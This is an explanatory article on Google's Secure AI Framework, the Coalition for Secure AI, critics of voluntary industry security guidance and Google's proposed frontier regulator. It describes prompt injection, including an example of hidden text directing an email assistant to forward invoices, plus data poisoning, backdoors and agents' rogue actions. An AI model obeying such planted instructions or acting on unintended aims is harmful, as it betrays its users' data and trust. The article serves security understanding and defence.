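# Reception and criticism of Google's Secure AI Framework and industry-led AI security coalitions

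## What SAIF and CoSAI are

The Secure AI Framework (SAIF) is voluntary guidance on protecting AI systems from attack, which Google first published in June 2023. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is a group of mostly technology companies that has worked on free guidance in the same field since July 2024. Google co-founded it, and OASIS Open, a non-profit standards body, hosts it. People outside Google have variously called this work a useful starting point, too general to act on, and a set of rules that vendors write for themselves.

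Google's *Why SAIF?* presents SAIF as a public version of the internal framework the company follows to secure its own production and use of AI. It recommends SAIF to any organisation that creates AI models, products or features.

### What it means to secure an AI system

Security here means protection against deliberate attempts to steal an AI system, corrupt it or turn it against its users. An AI system shares most of its weak points with other software, since it runs on servers, has user accounts and includes code written by other people. Other weak points are specific to AI. A model's behaviour comes from its training data and its weights, the numbers that training produces, so an attacker can target either. Another weak point is that a language model receives its instructions and the material it processes as one stream of text.

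Prompt injection exploits that last fact. An attacker hides instructions in text that the system will read, to get the system to follow them. Suppose an assistant summarises a person's email, and a stranger sends a message with a line in white type telling the assistant to forward recent invoices to an outside address. If the assistant treats the line as a command, the stranger gets the invoices without breaking a password. Google's *SAIF Risk Map* describes the risk as inherent in AI models, because a model may confuse instructions with input data.

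Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with training data to change how the model will behave. For instance, the attacker might slip mislabelled examples into a spam filter's training data until the filter lets a certain sender through. Google's *Risk Self Assessment*, an online questionnaire, likens the effect to rewriting part of an application's logic. In model theft, which Google calls model exfiltration, the thief copies the model's code or weights from the machines that store or run it. The owner loses expensive property, and the thief can search the copy for further weaknesses undisturbed.

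In security, a control is a specific measure that reduces such a risk, for example checking inputs or limiting who can open the file that holds the weights.

### The six elements of June 2023

Google announced SAIF on 8 June 2023 in a blog post by Royal Hansen and Phil Venables, as SiliconANGLE's *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models* (2023) reported. Hansen led Privacy, Safety and Security, the central engineering team that builds Google's protective technology, and Venables was chief information security officer at Google Cloud.

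Hansen was still at Google in late 2025 but seems to have stopped running that team. *Royal Hansen, VP of Engineering, Google* (2025), a biography in the records of the US Congress, describes his leadership of it in the past tense. Evan Kotsovinos was vice president for privacy, safety and security by October 2025, when he and Flynn signed *How we're securing the AI frontier* (2025). Hansen's author page on Google's blog, *Royal Hansen*, still lists his older title.

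In the launch post, Google called SAIF a "conceptual framework" and divided it into six elements. A companion guide, Google's *Secure AI Framework Approach*, adds actions under each. In plain words, with one action apiece, they are:

1. Extend existing security to AI systems. Companies already filter malicious commands out of text on its way to a database, and they can adapt that filtering to the prompts that reach a model.
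2. Watch for attacks on AI and prepare to respond. A security team can monitor what goes into a generative model and what comes out, and look for anomalies.
3. Automate defences, since attackers will probably use AI too. An analyst can have an AI tool read through a piece of malware and draft a rule for detecting it. People keep the important decisions, such as what counts as a threat.
4. Apply the same protections across the whole organisation. This means reviewing at intervals which models and AI applications are in use, and cutting back security tools and control frameworks that overlap.
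5. Keep testing and adjusting. A red team, a group of ethical hackers, attacks the system, and the organisation uses what they find to improve its defences.
6. Judge each system's risk by the business around it. An organisation can keep an inventory of its models with a risk profile for each, and secure a system that helps with medical or financial decisions more heavily than one for marketing.

Google describes the elements as levers to use together, so their numbering does not imply a sequence. Before using them, Google says, an organisation should work out what business problem the AI will solve and what data that requires, assemble a team that includes lawyers and data scientists as well as security staff, and teach everyone on the team the basics of how models work.

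Much of the list is ordinary computer security that Google deliberately applied to a new kind of software. Venables told Axios on launch day that basic measures can manage many of the risks of AI, and that "you've got to have the basics right" even while looking for more advanced approaches (*Google lays out its vision for securing AI*, 2023). Google also presented SAIF as consistent with the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023.

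### The Coalition for Secure AI

Google had promised in 2023 to involve other companies in SAIF. After about a year of preparation by Google, Adkins and Venables (2024) announced the coalition at the Aspen Security Forum on 18 July 2024 in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*. The thirteen other founding members were Amazon, Anthropic, Chainguard, Cisco, Cohere, GenLab, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, PayPal and Wiz. By September 2025, Chainguard was missing from the list of founding sponsors.

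In its charter, CoSAI (2024) limits itself to security risks specific to AI systems, such as prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft. It excludes what it calls content safety: misinformation, hallucinations (false statements a model makes up), bias, abusive content, and the use of models to write malware or phishing messages. Google went slightly further in its 2023 guide to SAIF, telling organisations to prepare for hate speech and violent images in a model's output. CoSAI cannot easily extend its scope in the same way, because OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2022), which govern the coalition, allow its board to clarify or narrow the scope of work but not to widen it.

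That board, the Project Governing Board, controls strategy and budget and approves official publications. Each sponsoring organisation may appoint one voting member, and the Technical Steering Committee sends one more, according to CoSAI's *Mission and Scope*. CoSAI's *Join Us* lists annual dues from $1,300 for universities, non-profit trade associations and some government agencies to $70,000 for a premier sponsor, but the votes are equal regardless of dues.

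A sponsor's rank does matter on the steering committee, which directs the technical work. The governance rules that CoSAI (2024) approved in August 2024 and amended in October 2025 let each premier or founding sponsor appoint one member. The board, by consensus, also appoints at least two members from outside the sponsors, but no more than one per active workstream. The committee must choose its board representative from these outside members, so that no company gets two board votes.

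*CosAI welcomes OWASP!* (van der Veer, 2025) reported that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, was the first outsider invited, after a unanimous board decision in March 2025. By the summer of 2026, CoSAI was also welcoming the AI Alliance and the Cloud Security Alliance to the committee (CoSAI, 2026). The chairs come from sponsors. CoSAI's GitHub page lists David LaBianca of Google and Omar Santos of Cisco as chairs of the board, and J.R. Rao of IBM and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic as chairs of the steering committee.

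Anyone who signs a contributor agreement can help write the guidance without paying a fee. Contributors work in public code repositories, and even workstream leaders don't have to belong to a sponsor. Once the contributors agree on a finished text, the steering committee and the board have five days to review it. The steering committee then votes, and the board makes the final decision.

CoSAI started with three workstreams. The software supply chain workstream deals with provenance, meaning who trained a model, on what, and whether anyone has altered it since. Another advises defenders on what to invest in as AI changes attack and defence. The third, on risk governance, is building a common list of risks and controls, with a checklist and a scorecard. In June 2025 CoSAI added a fourth workstream on secure designs for agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools instead of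 only producing text (OASIS Open, *Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes Palo Alto Networks and Snyk*, 2025).

CoSAI's output so far consists of papers and frameworks. In September 2025 it published a paper on signing model files cryptographically so that users can detect tampering, and in October a framework for responding to AI security incidents. In 2026 it published papers on the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools and data, and on how agents should prove their identity. In May of that year it published a framework for dividing security duties among the organisations involved in an AI system.

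Membership grew quickly in the first year and then levelled off. Google counted 35 industry partners in October 2024, and OASIS Open counted 45 in June 2025. OASIS Open's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026) gives the number as "more than 40" in February 2026. The ten premier sponsors were then Meta, EY, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, PayPal, Snyk, Trend Micro and Zscaler. Palo Alto Networks, which had become a premier sponsor in June 2025, was no longer on the list.

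CoSAI, NIST and two OWASP projects became charter members of MOSAIC, an effort to make AI security guidance from different bodies consistent, which CIS announced in *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026). Two months later, Nvidia launched a separate Open Secure AI Alliance, which Muncaster (2026) covered in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*.

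### From six elements to a risk map

SAIF changed a good deal after 2023. On 24 October 2024, *SAIF Risk Assessment* (Adkins and Venables, 2024) introduced a questionnaire and a risk map meant to turn the conceptual framework into "an actionable checklist".

The risk map is a diagram of an AI system with four areas: data, infrastructure, model and application. Google places 15 risks on it and marks where each one enters the system, where it becomes visible and where an organisation can address it. Data poisoning, for example, can enter before anyone collects the data, during processing and training, or while the data sits in storage. It becomes visible during filtering and evaluation, or later, when the finished model misbehaves. Organisations can address it early by cleaning the data, restricting access to it and checking that nobody has changed it. They can address model theft by hardening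 the machines that store and serve the model. Google's *SAIF Map* separates the half of the diagram that matters to those who train or fine-tune models from the half for those who build products on a model, so a firm that only buys access can skip much of it.

The questionnaire has 13 questions about how an organisation uses AI and how it protects its data, models and applications. Respondents receive a report of relevant risks and suggested controls based on their answers. One question asks whether the organisation has a complete inventory of its models and datasets. Google links this question to data poisoning, tampering with a model's source and model theft, since an organisation without a complete inventory will struggle to notice that somebody has altered or copied a model or dataset.

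CoSAI's charter had kept SAIF separate from the coalition but allowed Google to contribute parts of it. On 16 September 2025, CoSAI's host, OASIS Open, announced that Google had done so (*Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI*, 2025). The donated material became the CoSAI Risk Map, which the coalition now maintains and extends in a public repository. Google continued to publish SAIF and its own map, so the two organizations manage separate but related maps.

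Three weeks later, on 6 October, Google announced SAIF 2.0, which adds a separate risk map and further controls for AI agents. The 2024 questionnaire already covered agents, and the original map already included "rogue actions", where a model's output sets off something unintended in a connected tool. Kotsovinos and Flynn also gave three principles for Google's own agents: it must be clear which people control an agent, the agent may do only a restricted range of things, and people must be able to see what it plans and does. For the email assistant above, this would mean that a known person answers for it, it cannot send mail to strangers without permission, and somebody can look up afterwards what it did and why. Limiting its powers would help even if the hidden instruction got past every filter.

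### No duty to follow, no certificate

Google offers SAIF as voluntary guidance. It provides the questionnaire "for informational purposes only", disclaims liability and advises users to consult a security professional. Google does not collect the answers. An organisation that completes the questionnaire receives a list of risks but no certificate.

CoSAI's sponsors pay dues and sign a contributor agreement when they join, and those with a board seat promise not to assert patents against anyone who implements a specification the board has approved. The OASIS rules don't require anyone, even sponsors that voted for it on the board, to put CoSAI's guidance into practice, and they provide no scheme for auditing or certifying those who say they have.

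A CoSAI document could still become binding on a supplier if a government wrote it into a contract. The board may adopt a text as a formal specification and, after three statements of use, nominate it as an OASIS standard. The nominated specification then goes through public review. OASIS Open points out that governments refer to many OASIS standards in policy and procurement.

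## The view that SAIF is a useful starting point, and the charge of vagueness

Security practitioners who commented on SAIF in its first days mostly welcomed it because the field had very little written guidance. John Bambenek, principal threat hunter at the security company Netenrich, told SC Magazine in June 2023 that people were borrowing analogies from older security work and "making it up on the fly". He said nobody really knew yet what a penetration test (an authorised break-in) of an AI system should look like. He valued the framework because the industry could now find out which parts of it worked.

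Sounil Yu, chief information security officer at JupiterOne, called SAIF a great start. He liked that it rested on principles already in the frameworks of NIST and ISO, the international standards body. He thought the industry still needed a bridge between the controls companies already had and those that AI systems require. Both men worked for companies that sell security products or services, and such companies gain when businesses worry about a new risk. They were also commenting only days after SAIF was published, when hardly anyone outside Google could have tried it.

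A later endorsement was more specific. In November 2025 the software consultancy Thoughtworks (2025) included SAIF in its Technology Radar, a regular series of opinions on tools and techniques. It called SAIF "a concise, actionable playbook" and found its attention to agents especially timely. Yet it rated SAIF only "Assess", the third of four ratings, below "Adopt" and "Trial". "Assess" means that something is worth exploring to see how it would affect one's own organisation, while "Trial" means that companies should try it on a project that can bear some risk. SAIF is not on the current Radar, but Thoughtworks does not keep reviewing old entries and regards recent ones as probably still relevant. Thoughtworks sells advice on such choices, and it did not describe using SAIF on a client's system.

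The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, also recommends SAIF. Its *AI Security Governance* (2025) names SAIF and the Alliance's own AI Controls Matrix as ready-made structures for companies that have not finished their AI policies. This endorsement is less independent than it looks, because Google paid for the survey behind it and helped write the questions.

### What the critics found missing

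In SC Magazine's report, Bambenek and Yu thought SAIF already gave organisations a starting point, but Piyush Pandey, chief executive of Pathlock, said that for SAIF "to become relevant", someone would have to define controls that provided one. He compared AI security with what followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law on corporate financial reporting. The act created a need for separation of duties. For example, the employee who enters a new supplier in the accounts should not also be able to approve payments to it. Companies applied such controls to their financial software, and an industry grew up to test them. Pandey thought AI systems needed something similar.

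Pathlock sells software for this kind of control, so Pandey had a commercial interest in pointing out the gap, but his point is sound. An auditor can look up whether one employee holds both permissions, but has no comparable way to check whether a company has followed SAIF's first element and extended its existing security to AI.

Guy Podjarny, the founder of the security company Snyk, raised the same problem with Royal Hansen in *SAIF*, an episode of a podcast that Snyk sponsors. Podjarny called the framework "very powerful" but also "quite high-level", more a way to think about the problem than a set of steps. Near the end, he said that many of its phases were "quite theoretical" and that people might need more hand-holding. Podjarny had little reason to be hard on his guest, which makes the criticism more credible. The two men knew each other from the Open Source Security Foundation, and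 Snyk later became a premier sponsor of CoSAI.

Their conversation also exposed an ambiguity about whether the six elements must be completed in order. Podjarny asked whether a company must do the first before the fourth, and Hansen agreed, although Google had ruled out a fixed order in its written guide. Hansen welcomed the idea of dividing each element into finer levels so that a company could measure its progress.

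Podjarny then pressed him on how a company would spot a data poisoning attempt and investigate it afterwards. Hansen answered that very few companies train large models from scratch, so most should worry first about how they run a model. When Podjarny objected that many companies fine-tune models on their own data, Hansen said that securing this work takes hands-on experience and that security teams have to "lock arms" with AI specialists. Google had added three AI researchers to its own red team. Hansen thus indicated whom a company without such specialists should hire, but he did not explain how to detect poisoning.

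### The replies from Hansen and Venables

Hansen did not dispute that SAIF was general. He described it more as a way to get different experts working together on each problem than as a recipe, and he promised "a lot more detail over the coming quarters and years". He said Google was preparing the next layer of technical and procedural guidance for every element, and that he expected other organisations to contribute.

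He began with generalities because his main worry was that companies, in their rush to adopt AI, would disregard 25 years of experience in software security and create vulnerabilities unrelated to the model. AI projects have sometimes developed outside the IT department, using tools the security team does not know. A company with such projects needs to find out what software it is running before it takes on anything more exotic.

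Phil Venables, who had remarked on getting the basics right, told Axios that mature organisations already used many of SAIF's practices elsewhere, and that managing AI security was much like managing access to data. He added that Google was "not so arrogant" as to think nobody could suggest improvements. Techzine's *Google's Secure AI Framework democratizes responsible AI use* similarly described much of SAIF as familiar and applicable to conventional software too.

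This defence works better for some risks than for others. Access controls protect a model's weights much as they protect any valuable file, but prompt injection is harder to prevent. Podjarny compared it with SQL injection, an older attack that smuggles commands into a database. He suggested that programmers have a finite set of correct answers to SQL injection, whereas prompt injection is more like phishing and may never go away. Hansen broadly agreed. He favoured defences at several layers because filters have limits, and pointed out that the risk arises when the system acts. In VentureBeat's *Google Cloud's security chief warns cyber defenses must evolve*, Venables also went beyond the basics, calling for specific controls on training and fine-tuning to prevent tampering that could leave a hidden backdoor in a model.

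### Prompt injection in the later guidance

Prompt injection is a good test of whether Google delivered the detail that Hansen promised, because ordinary security does least against it. In its 2023 launch post, Google explicitly linked one defence to the attack, the adapted database filtering in SAIF's first element. The companion guide advised organisations to stay up to date on new attacks, including prompt injection, so that they could "take steps" against them, but it did not name the steps.

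The later risk map is much more specific. Google's *Risks* distinguishes direct prompt injection, which the user types in, from indirect prompt injection, which reaches the model through a document, email or website. It warns that text inside an image can have the same effect. It assigns responsibility both to those who train models and to those who build products on them, and it lists three controls: checking and cleaning inputs, doing the same to outputs, and training and testing the model against hostile prompts.

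Pandey had asked for defined controls. Google's controls have names, owners and lists of the risks they address, but their definitions give little detail. On inputs, Google's *Controls* says to "block or restrict adversarial queries to AI models". A developer must still work out how to recognise such a query, and how many can get through before the defence counts as a failure. Google's list of risks and its list of controls also disagree in places. In the first, Google recommends checking outputs to address insecure model output, but in the second it links that risk to adversarial training and testing.

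Google's online questionnaire does not specify how good a defence must be. To assess the risk of prompt injection, Google asks whether an organisation does adversarial testing and training, and whether it builds or deploys agents. A company that had done one weak round of testing and training could truthfully answer yes to the first question.

The guidance on agents, which Google expanded with SAIF 2.0, is easier to act on. Google's *Focus on Agents* tells developers to separate an agent's standing instructions clearly from user data and other inputs. It says the agent's permissions should also change with the task, so an agent filling in a form should share only the information appropriate to that form. Users should approve any action that alters their data or that the agent takes on their behalf. An auditor could check that last requirement by watching whether an email assistant asks before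 it sends a message. Even so, *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025) described the company's framework for agent security as "aspirational".

In *SAIF in the real world*, Chuvakin and Stone of Google Cloud add advice on where the danger is greatest. They compare three hypothetical assistants that use language models. One answers new employees' questions inside a company, another is open to anyone on the internet, and the third can cancel orders and buy replacements for customers. Prompt injection threatens all three, but Chuvakin and Stone judge the public chatbot riskier than the internal one, and the customer-service assistant riskier still because it can act. This gives a security team a reason to deal with the customer-service assistant first.

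Google Cloud recommends filtering with an AI firewall that inspects every input and output, and gives its own Model Armor as an example. The most concrete advice on filtering therefore leads to a Google product, and SAIF's list of controls sets no minimum standard that a buyer could use to compare Model Armor with a rival product.

Hansen's promise has largely come true. Google now tells organisations which controls to use against prompt injection and who should apply them, but seldom how well the controls must work. Much of the apparent disagreement among the outside assessors also arose because they were writing at different times. Pandey and Podjarny were judging six general elements, whereas Thoughtworks was praising a later risk map with named controls.

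### Attacks on models and dangerous models

The phrase "model-specific risk" has two meanings that call for different guidance. It can refer to attacks on a model, such as poisoning its training data or copying its weights. Google mentioned several of these in 2023, and SAIF now lists them with controls. The phrase can also refer to what a model might do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or acting on aims its developers did not intend.

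Google handles this kind of danger mainly through Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a set of procedures for its own most advanced models. The framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a severe risk without precautions. Some levels cover cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Others cover AI research, because greatly speeding it up could reduce society's ability to manage the risks of AI. Staff test new models for signs that they are approaching a level. If a model reaches one, the company must decide that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model to the public.

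SAIF and this framework overlap a little. Both deal with the theft of weights, since a thief could use a stolen model's dangerous abilities. SAIF's entry on rogue actions also mentions misalignment, but Google uses the word there for accidents in planning or reasoning, such as an agent emailing the wrong person named Mike.

In 2023, Yu called SAIF "compelling and necessary" partly because AI systems might come to act against human values, with catastrophic and irreversible results. SAIF's six elements did not address that danger directly. Google covers dangerous model abilities in a separate framework, and Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* dates its first version to 17 May 2024, eleven months after SAIF. That part of Yu's comment is therefore weak evidence for SAIF as security guidance. His point that SAIF draws on the NIST and ISO frameworks is better evidence. The criticism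 that SAIF ignores attacks on models is now out of date. SAIF does give little coverage to dangerous abilities, as some might complain, but Google assigned that subject to the other framework.

### Evidence on adoption and results

None of these assessors offered evidence that SAIF had made an organisation safer. No independent study appears to have compared security incidents at organisations that follow SAIF with incidents elsewhere. There is also no reliable count of SAIF's users, and Google's questionnaire cannot be used to produce one because the company does not collect the answers.

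One published poll, displayed beside Gartner's online discussion *OWASP top 10 for LLMs*, gives SAIF 10% and NIST's AI framework 50%. It doesn't show the question or the number of voters. Every share is a multiple of ten, as it would be if only ten people had voted, so the poll is no basis for an estimate.

Better surveys have covered other topics. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) reported results from 113 chief information security officers, 61% of whose organisations were aligning with the NIST framework. It gave no figure for SAIF, but it covered measures close to SAIF's three controls for prompt injection. Only 19% had defences that detect and stop such attacks, 16% used adversarial testing designed for AI, and 15% filtered outputs. IANS said these numbers were low partly because the techniques are difficult and immature, and 37% of respondents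 said that adversarial testing was not currently a priority. More precise guidance would not by itself remove either obstacle.

The survey that Google paid for comes closer to measuring results, but it measures confidence rather than security. The Cloud Security Alliance questioned 300 IT and security professionals in the summer of 2025 and reported the results in *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025). Where organisations had comprehensive AI policies, 48% of respondents felt confident about protecting their AI systems, compared with 23% where policies were partial and 16% where organisations were still developing them. The Alliance credited good governance for the difference, but organisations with complete policies may also have had more money and staff from the start. The Alliance's summary also does not separate organisations that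 used SAIF from those that used something else.

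## The view that voluntary industry rules are not enough

Companies would be free to ignore SAIF even if Google gave every control in it a precise definition and a pass mark. Some critics therefore care less about what voluntary guidance contains than about who writes it and what happens to companies that disregard it.

### The enforcement argument

The argument about disregard runs like this:

1. Securing an AI system costs money and can delay a product.
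2. Much of the harm from an insecure system falls on people other than the company that built it, such as customers whose data leaks.
3. A company can therefore sometimes gain by doing less than the guidance recommends.
4. Voluntary guidance carries no penalty for doing less, and usually nobody checks.
5. So companies will follow it where it suits them and skip it where it doesn't.

A writer in Tech Policy Press called voluntary AI promises without penalties or a watchdog a "handshake agreement" that companies would probably break. Writers for Brookings, a Washington think tank, warned that without enforceable standards some companies would cut corners for profit and leave everyone else to deal with the consequences.

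The strength of the argument depends on who is harmed. A developer loses its own property if its model weights are stolen, so it has a reason to protect them without being told. If an email assistant forwards invoices to a stranger, the user loses a lot, but the company that makes the assistant may lose very little. Customers can also write security requirements into contracts, which gives suppliers a reason to follow guidance that no law requires. If the argument is right, compliance will therefore be uneven, with the worst gaps where outsiders can't see them.

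### How companies kept their White House commitments

Nobody has tested that prediction on SAIF, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a similar set of promises. In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies, including Google, to make eight commitments on AI safety and security, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments carried no penalties, and the White House set up no way to monitor them.

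The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then searched each company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it had done what each indicator described. If they found no public evidence, the company scored zero on that indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

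The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, Anthropic second with 80% and Google third with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. Scores varied just as much between commitments:

| Commitment | Google | Average of 16 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 100% | 92% |
| Research on risks to society | 100% | 55% |
| Public reporting on models | 86% | 64% |
| Sharing information on risks | 75% | 53% |
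| Red-teaming | 67% | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 67% | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 50% | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 33% | 17% or 23% |

The high average for marking content is misleading because companies that made no audio or image models got the points automatically. The two averages for model weights differ because the study's text lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, but its results table shows Palantir with full marks.

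The companies had promised to store model weights securely, restrict access to staff who need it and run a programme to detect insider threats. Google got credit only for restricting access. SAIF tells other organisations to protect their models from theft, but there was little public evidence of Google doing so itself.

Secrecy may explain some of this. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company that describes its defences in detail helps thieves. But they note that each of the three measures had been documented by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more than they did. Secrecy is a poor explanation for the low score on rewards for reporting flaws, where eight companies scored zero, because rewards only work if people know about them. All 16 companies had published what their models could do, which the researchers attribute to market forces. This is roughly the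 pattern the enforcement argument predicts.

The study is only indirect evidence about SAIF. The researchers measured what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did, and they had no earlier scores to show whether the promises changed anything. They also studied large AI companies that had made a public promise to a government. An organisation that adopts SAIF usually makes no such promise, so outsiders have even less to hold it to.

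Eight of the 16 companies were founding members of CoSAI, and three of those, Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, scored zero on model weight security. CoSAI was only five months old when the researchers stopped collecting evidence, so it had little time to affect the scores. But membership does not prove that a company secures its own models.

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, fit each company's role and let the public verify the results. They did not ask for penalties. SAIF does fairly well on roles, because its map separates those who train models from those who build on them, but it provides no means of public verification.

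### The vendor-interest argument

The other argument is that the large vendors behind industry guidance have different interests from the public and from smaller competitors. These vendors fund the guidance and vote on it, and at CoSAI sponsors hold all but one of the board seats. A large company can handle paperwork and testing that would strain a startup, so it loses little by recommending plenty of both. If nobody outside the group can overrule these companies, the guidance will tend to suit them.

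When CoSAI launched, Peter Wood, chief technology officer at Spectrum Search, made much of this argument in ITPro's *Transparency is “vital” in big tech’s new coalition on AI safety*. He worried most about who would be accountable. He feared that the guidelines could favour the members over the public, and that self-regulation could become "a wall against newer contenders". Without transparency, he said, the rules might be "more about managing the story around AI" than about security. Wood still approved of the coalition in principle, and thought it might produce standards sooner than government would alone. CoSAI had not yet published any guidance, so he was warning of a risk and could not cite a rule that favoured its members.

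In TechRadar's *What the Coalition for Secure AI means for the AI industry*, Doug Winter, chief executive of the sales software company Seismic, reported further objections from critics he did not name. They said that the members were mostly large technology companies and that prominent security firms such as Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet were missing. The complaint about security firms is now weaker, because several, including Palo Alto Networks, later became sponsors.

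The complaint about smaller players' influence has held up better. The CFO's *Is the new Coalition for Secure AI just a publicity stunt?* asked whether they would have "a meaningful say". They can draft text for free, but a startup that doesn't pay dues has no board seat of its own.

The argument for enforcement conflicts with the argument that industry guidance keeps startups out of the market. Guidance can only keep a startup out once a government or a large customer insists on it, which is roughly what supporters of enforcement want. Anyone who wants to make CoSAI's guidance binding therefore has more reason to worry about who wrote it.

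### Does SAIF tie its users to Google?

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026), a paper proposing a method for assessing AI security, described SAIF as "architectural guidelines tied to proprietary infrastructure". If that were right, following SAIF would mean buying from Google, and the vendor-interest argument would have a concrete example. But they gave no reasons for the claim, which appears only in part of one sentence and in a table cell that reads "Vendor-specific". They also used SAIF to design controls in their own method, which suggests that it works well enough without Google's infrastructure.

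SAIF's text doesn't support the claim. The six elements and the later controls describe tasks and leave the choice of tools open. Curry and Beanish call the controls "technology-agnostic" in *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, and the definitions they give support this. For example, one control requires an organisation to find and remove poisoned or sensitive training data, which it could do on any company's servers.

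Curry and Beanish recommend Google products for carrying out the controls, as one would expect in a guide for Google Cloud customers. For cleaning training data, they suggest Sensitive Data Protection to find and mask personal details, and Dataplex to raise an alert when the values in a dataset shift suspiciously. They propose five more Google tools for keeping an inventory of models and data. A company that uses another cloud provider gets the same list of tasks but much less help in doing them.

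Google has even less control over the donated risk map, because CoSAI's sponsors include Microsoft and IBM, which sell competing cloud services. Google can't tie that version to its own products without persuading these rivals. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz were therefore wrong about the framework, though their label would suit some of the guides Google has written to accompany it.

### The defence of industry guidance

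Winter answered the critics whose views he had reported by arguing that the companies building AI understand it and its dangers best. He wrote that governments would need time to catch up and that some rules were better than none. He saw CoSAI as a placeholder until governments were ready to take over.

Vendors' expertise is a good reason to let them draft guidance, but a weaker reason to let them approve it, since a government or an independent panel could ask the same experts for a draft and then decide for itself. The argument that industry groups act faster is stronger. CoSAI opened its workstream on agents within a year of its launch, and few legislatures move that fast.

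Defenders can also point out that, under OASIS's process, contributors write CoSAI's guidance in public, so a startup that suspects that a rule favours Microsoft or Google can follow the drafting and object. This meets much of Wood's demand for transparency but does less for accountability, because the startup can't vote the rule down.

Guy Podjarny asked Royal Hansen on the Snyk podcast whether SAIF might become a foundation for regulation. Hansen called it "a contribution to the discussion" and said that each country and its industry were still working out how to regulate. When Podjarny said that a framework designed to last would suit that purpose, Hansen added, "let's not freeze ourselves in any one moment of time".

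Hansen was not arguing against regulation, and his caution makes sense for technical detail because a law that prescribed the prompt filters of 2023 would soon have been out of date. It makes less sense as an objection to checking companies' defences, and Hansen did not say whether anyone should do that. A law could require companies to report which defences they use and how they tested them, without dictating which ones they choose.

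### Google's proposal for a frontier regulator

In June 2026, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, with more power than CoSAI. Industry would fund it, and a federal agency would oversee it. One model is FINRA, the private body that regulates US brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Such bodies write and enforce binding rules for their members, and the supervising agency has the final veto. FARO's board would include both independent directors and industry representatives, but Google leaves the proportions open.

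A company would become a member by developing a frontier model. The test could be whether training took more than 10^26 calculations, until NIST or FARO developed a better test based on what a model can do. Each member would publish its own safety and security framework, including its plans for protecting unreleased weights, and an outside auditor would check every year whether the company had followed it. Before releasing a substantially new model, the company would also attest to FARO that it had followed the framework and tested the model properly. Once FARO had adopted technical standards, auditors could check the models against them.

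To protect the companies under audit, Google wants auditors to work from a predefined set of documents. It also wants companies to be able to respond to the findings and plan corrections before the report becomes final, and the final report to go to FARO in confidence.

FARO would cover the few developers of the most advanced models, whereas SAIF is for any organisation that uses AI, so FARO is not a direct reply to SAIF's critics. It would not cover a bank with a customer-service chatbot, for example, and Google prefers to apply and update existing law for uses like that. Both address the theft of model weights, and FARO could make SAIF's advice on this mandatory. But the audit reports would be confidential, so the public still could not verify the results in the way Wang and colleagues recommended.

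Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared the proposals of five AI companies in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* and interpreted Google's as a form of self-certification. They noted that the auditors in Google's proposal would begin by checking whether a company had followed its own stated process, so a company with a weak process could pass. Anthropic, by contrast, wanted a government agency that could block the release of a dangerous model. Another critic, in Tech Policy Press, objected to Google's distinction between frontier AI and everyday AI, arguing that the company was "helping define what counts as an AI problem".

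The most detailed independent criticism addresses a closely related plan. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA that would test frontier models for up to thirty days before release. Three specialists, including former AI chiefs at the National Security Agency and NIST, responded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They thought the FINRA model could be reasonable but saw a conflict of interest in the funding. They compared it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies issuing securities paid the agencies that rated them. They proposed that money from outside the industry pay for all the standards writing, and that AI companies fund shared testing tools instead.

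That objection applies equally to FARO, which would also write standards with industry money. Their warning that an overseer without guaranteed access can evaluate only what companies let it see applies too, because Google wants auditors to work from predefined documents. The specialists also pointed out that FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry ones, but Google doesn't promise the same for FARO in its paper.

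Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, faced some of these objections on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026). Kevin Frazier, the host and a former Google legal assistant, asked whether FARO might be another attempt by big technology companies to build a "regulatory moat". Walker called such questions the right ones and said that FARO's designers should learn from existing bodies about boards and incentives. He then returned to the need for standards that keep pace with the technology and for experts who work at its cutting edge, but did not say who should control the board.

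Google's rivals were friendlier to Hassabis's plan. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk thought it was a good starting point (Fortune, 2026). Their approval makes it less likely that the plan favours Google in particular, but it doesn't reassure a small company that fears rules written by all the large ones.

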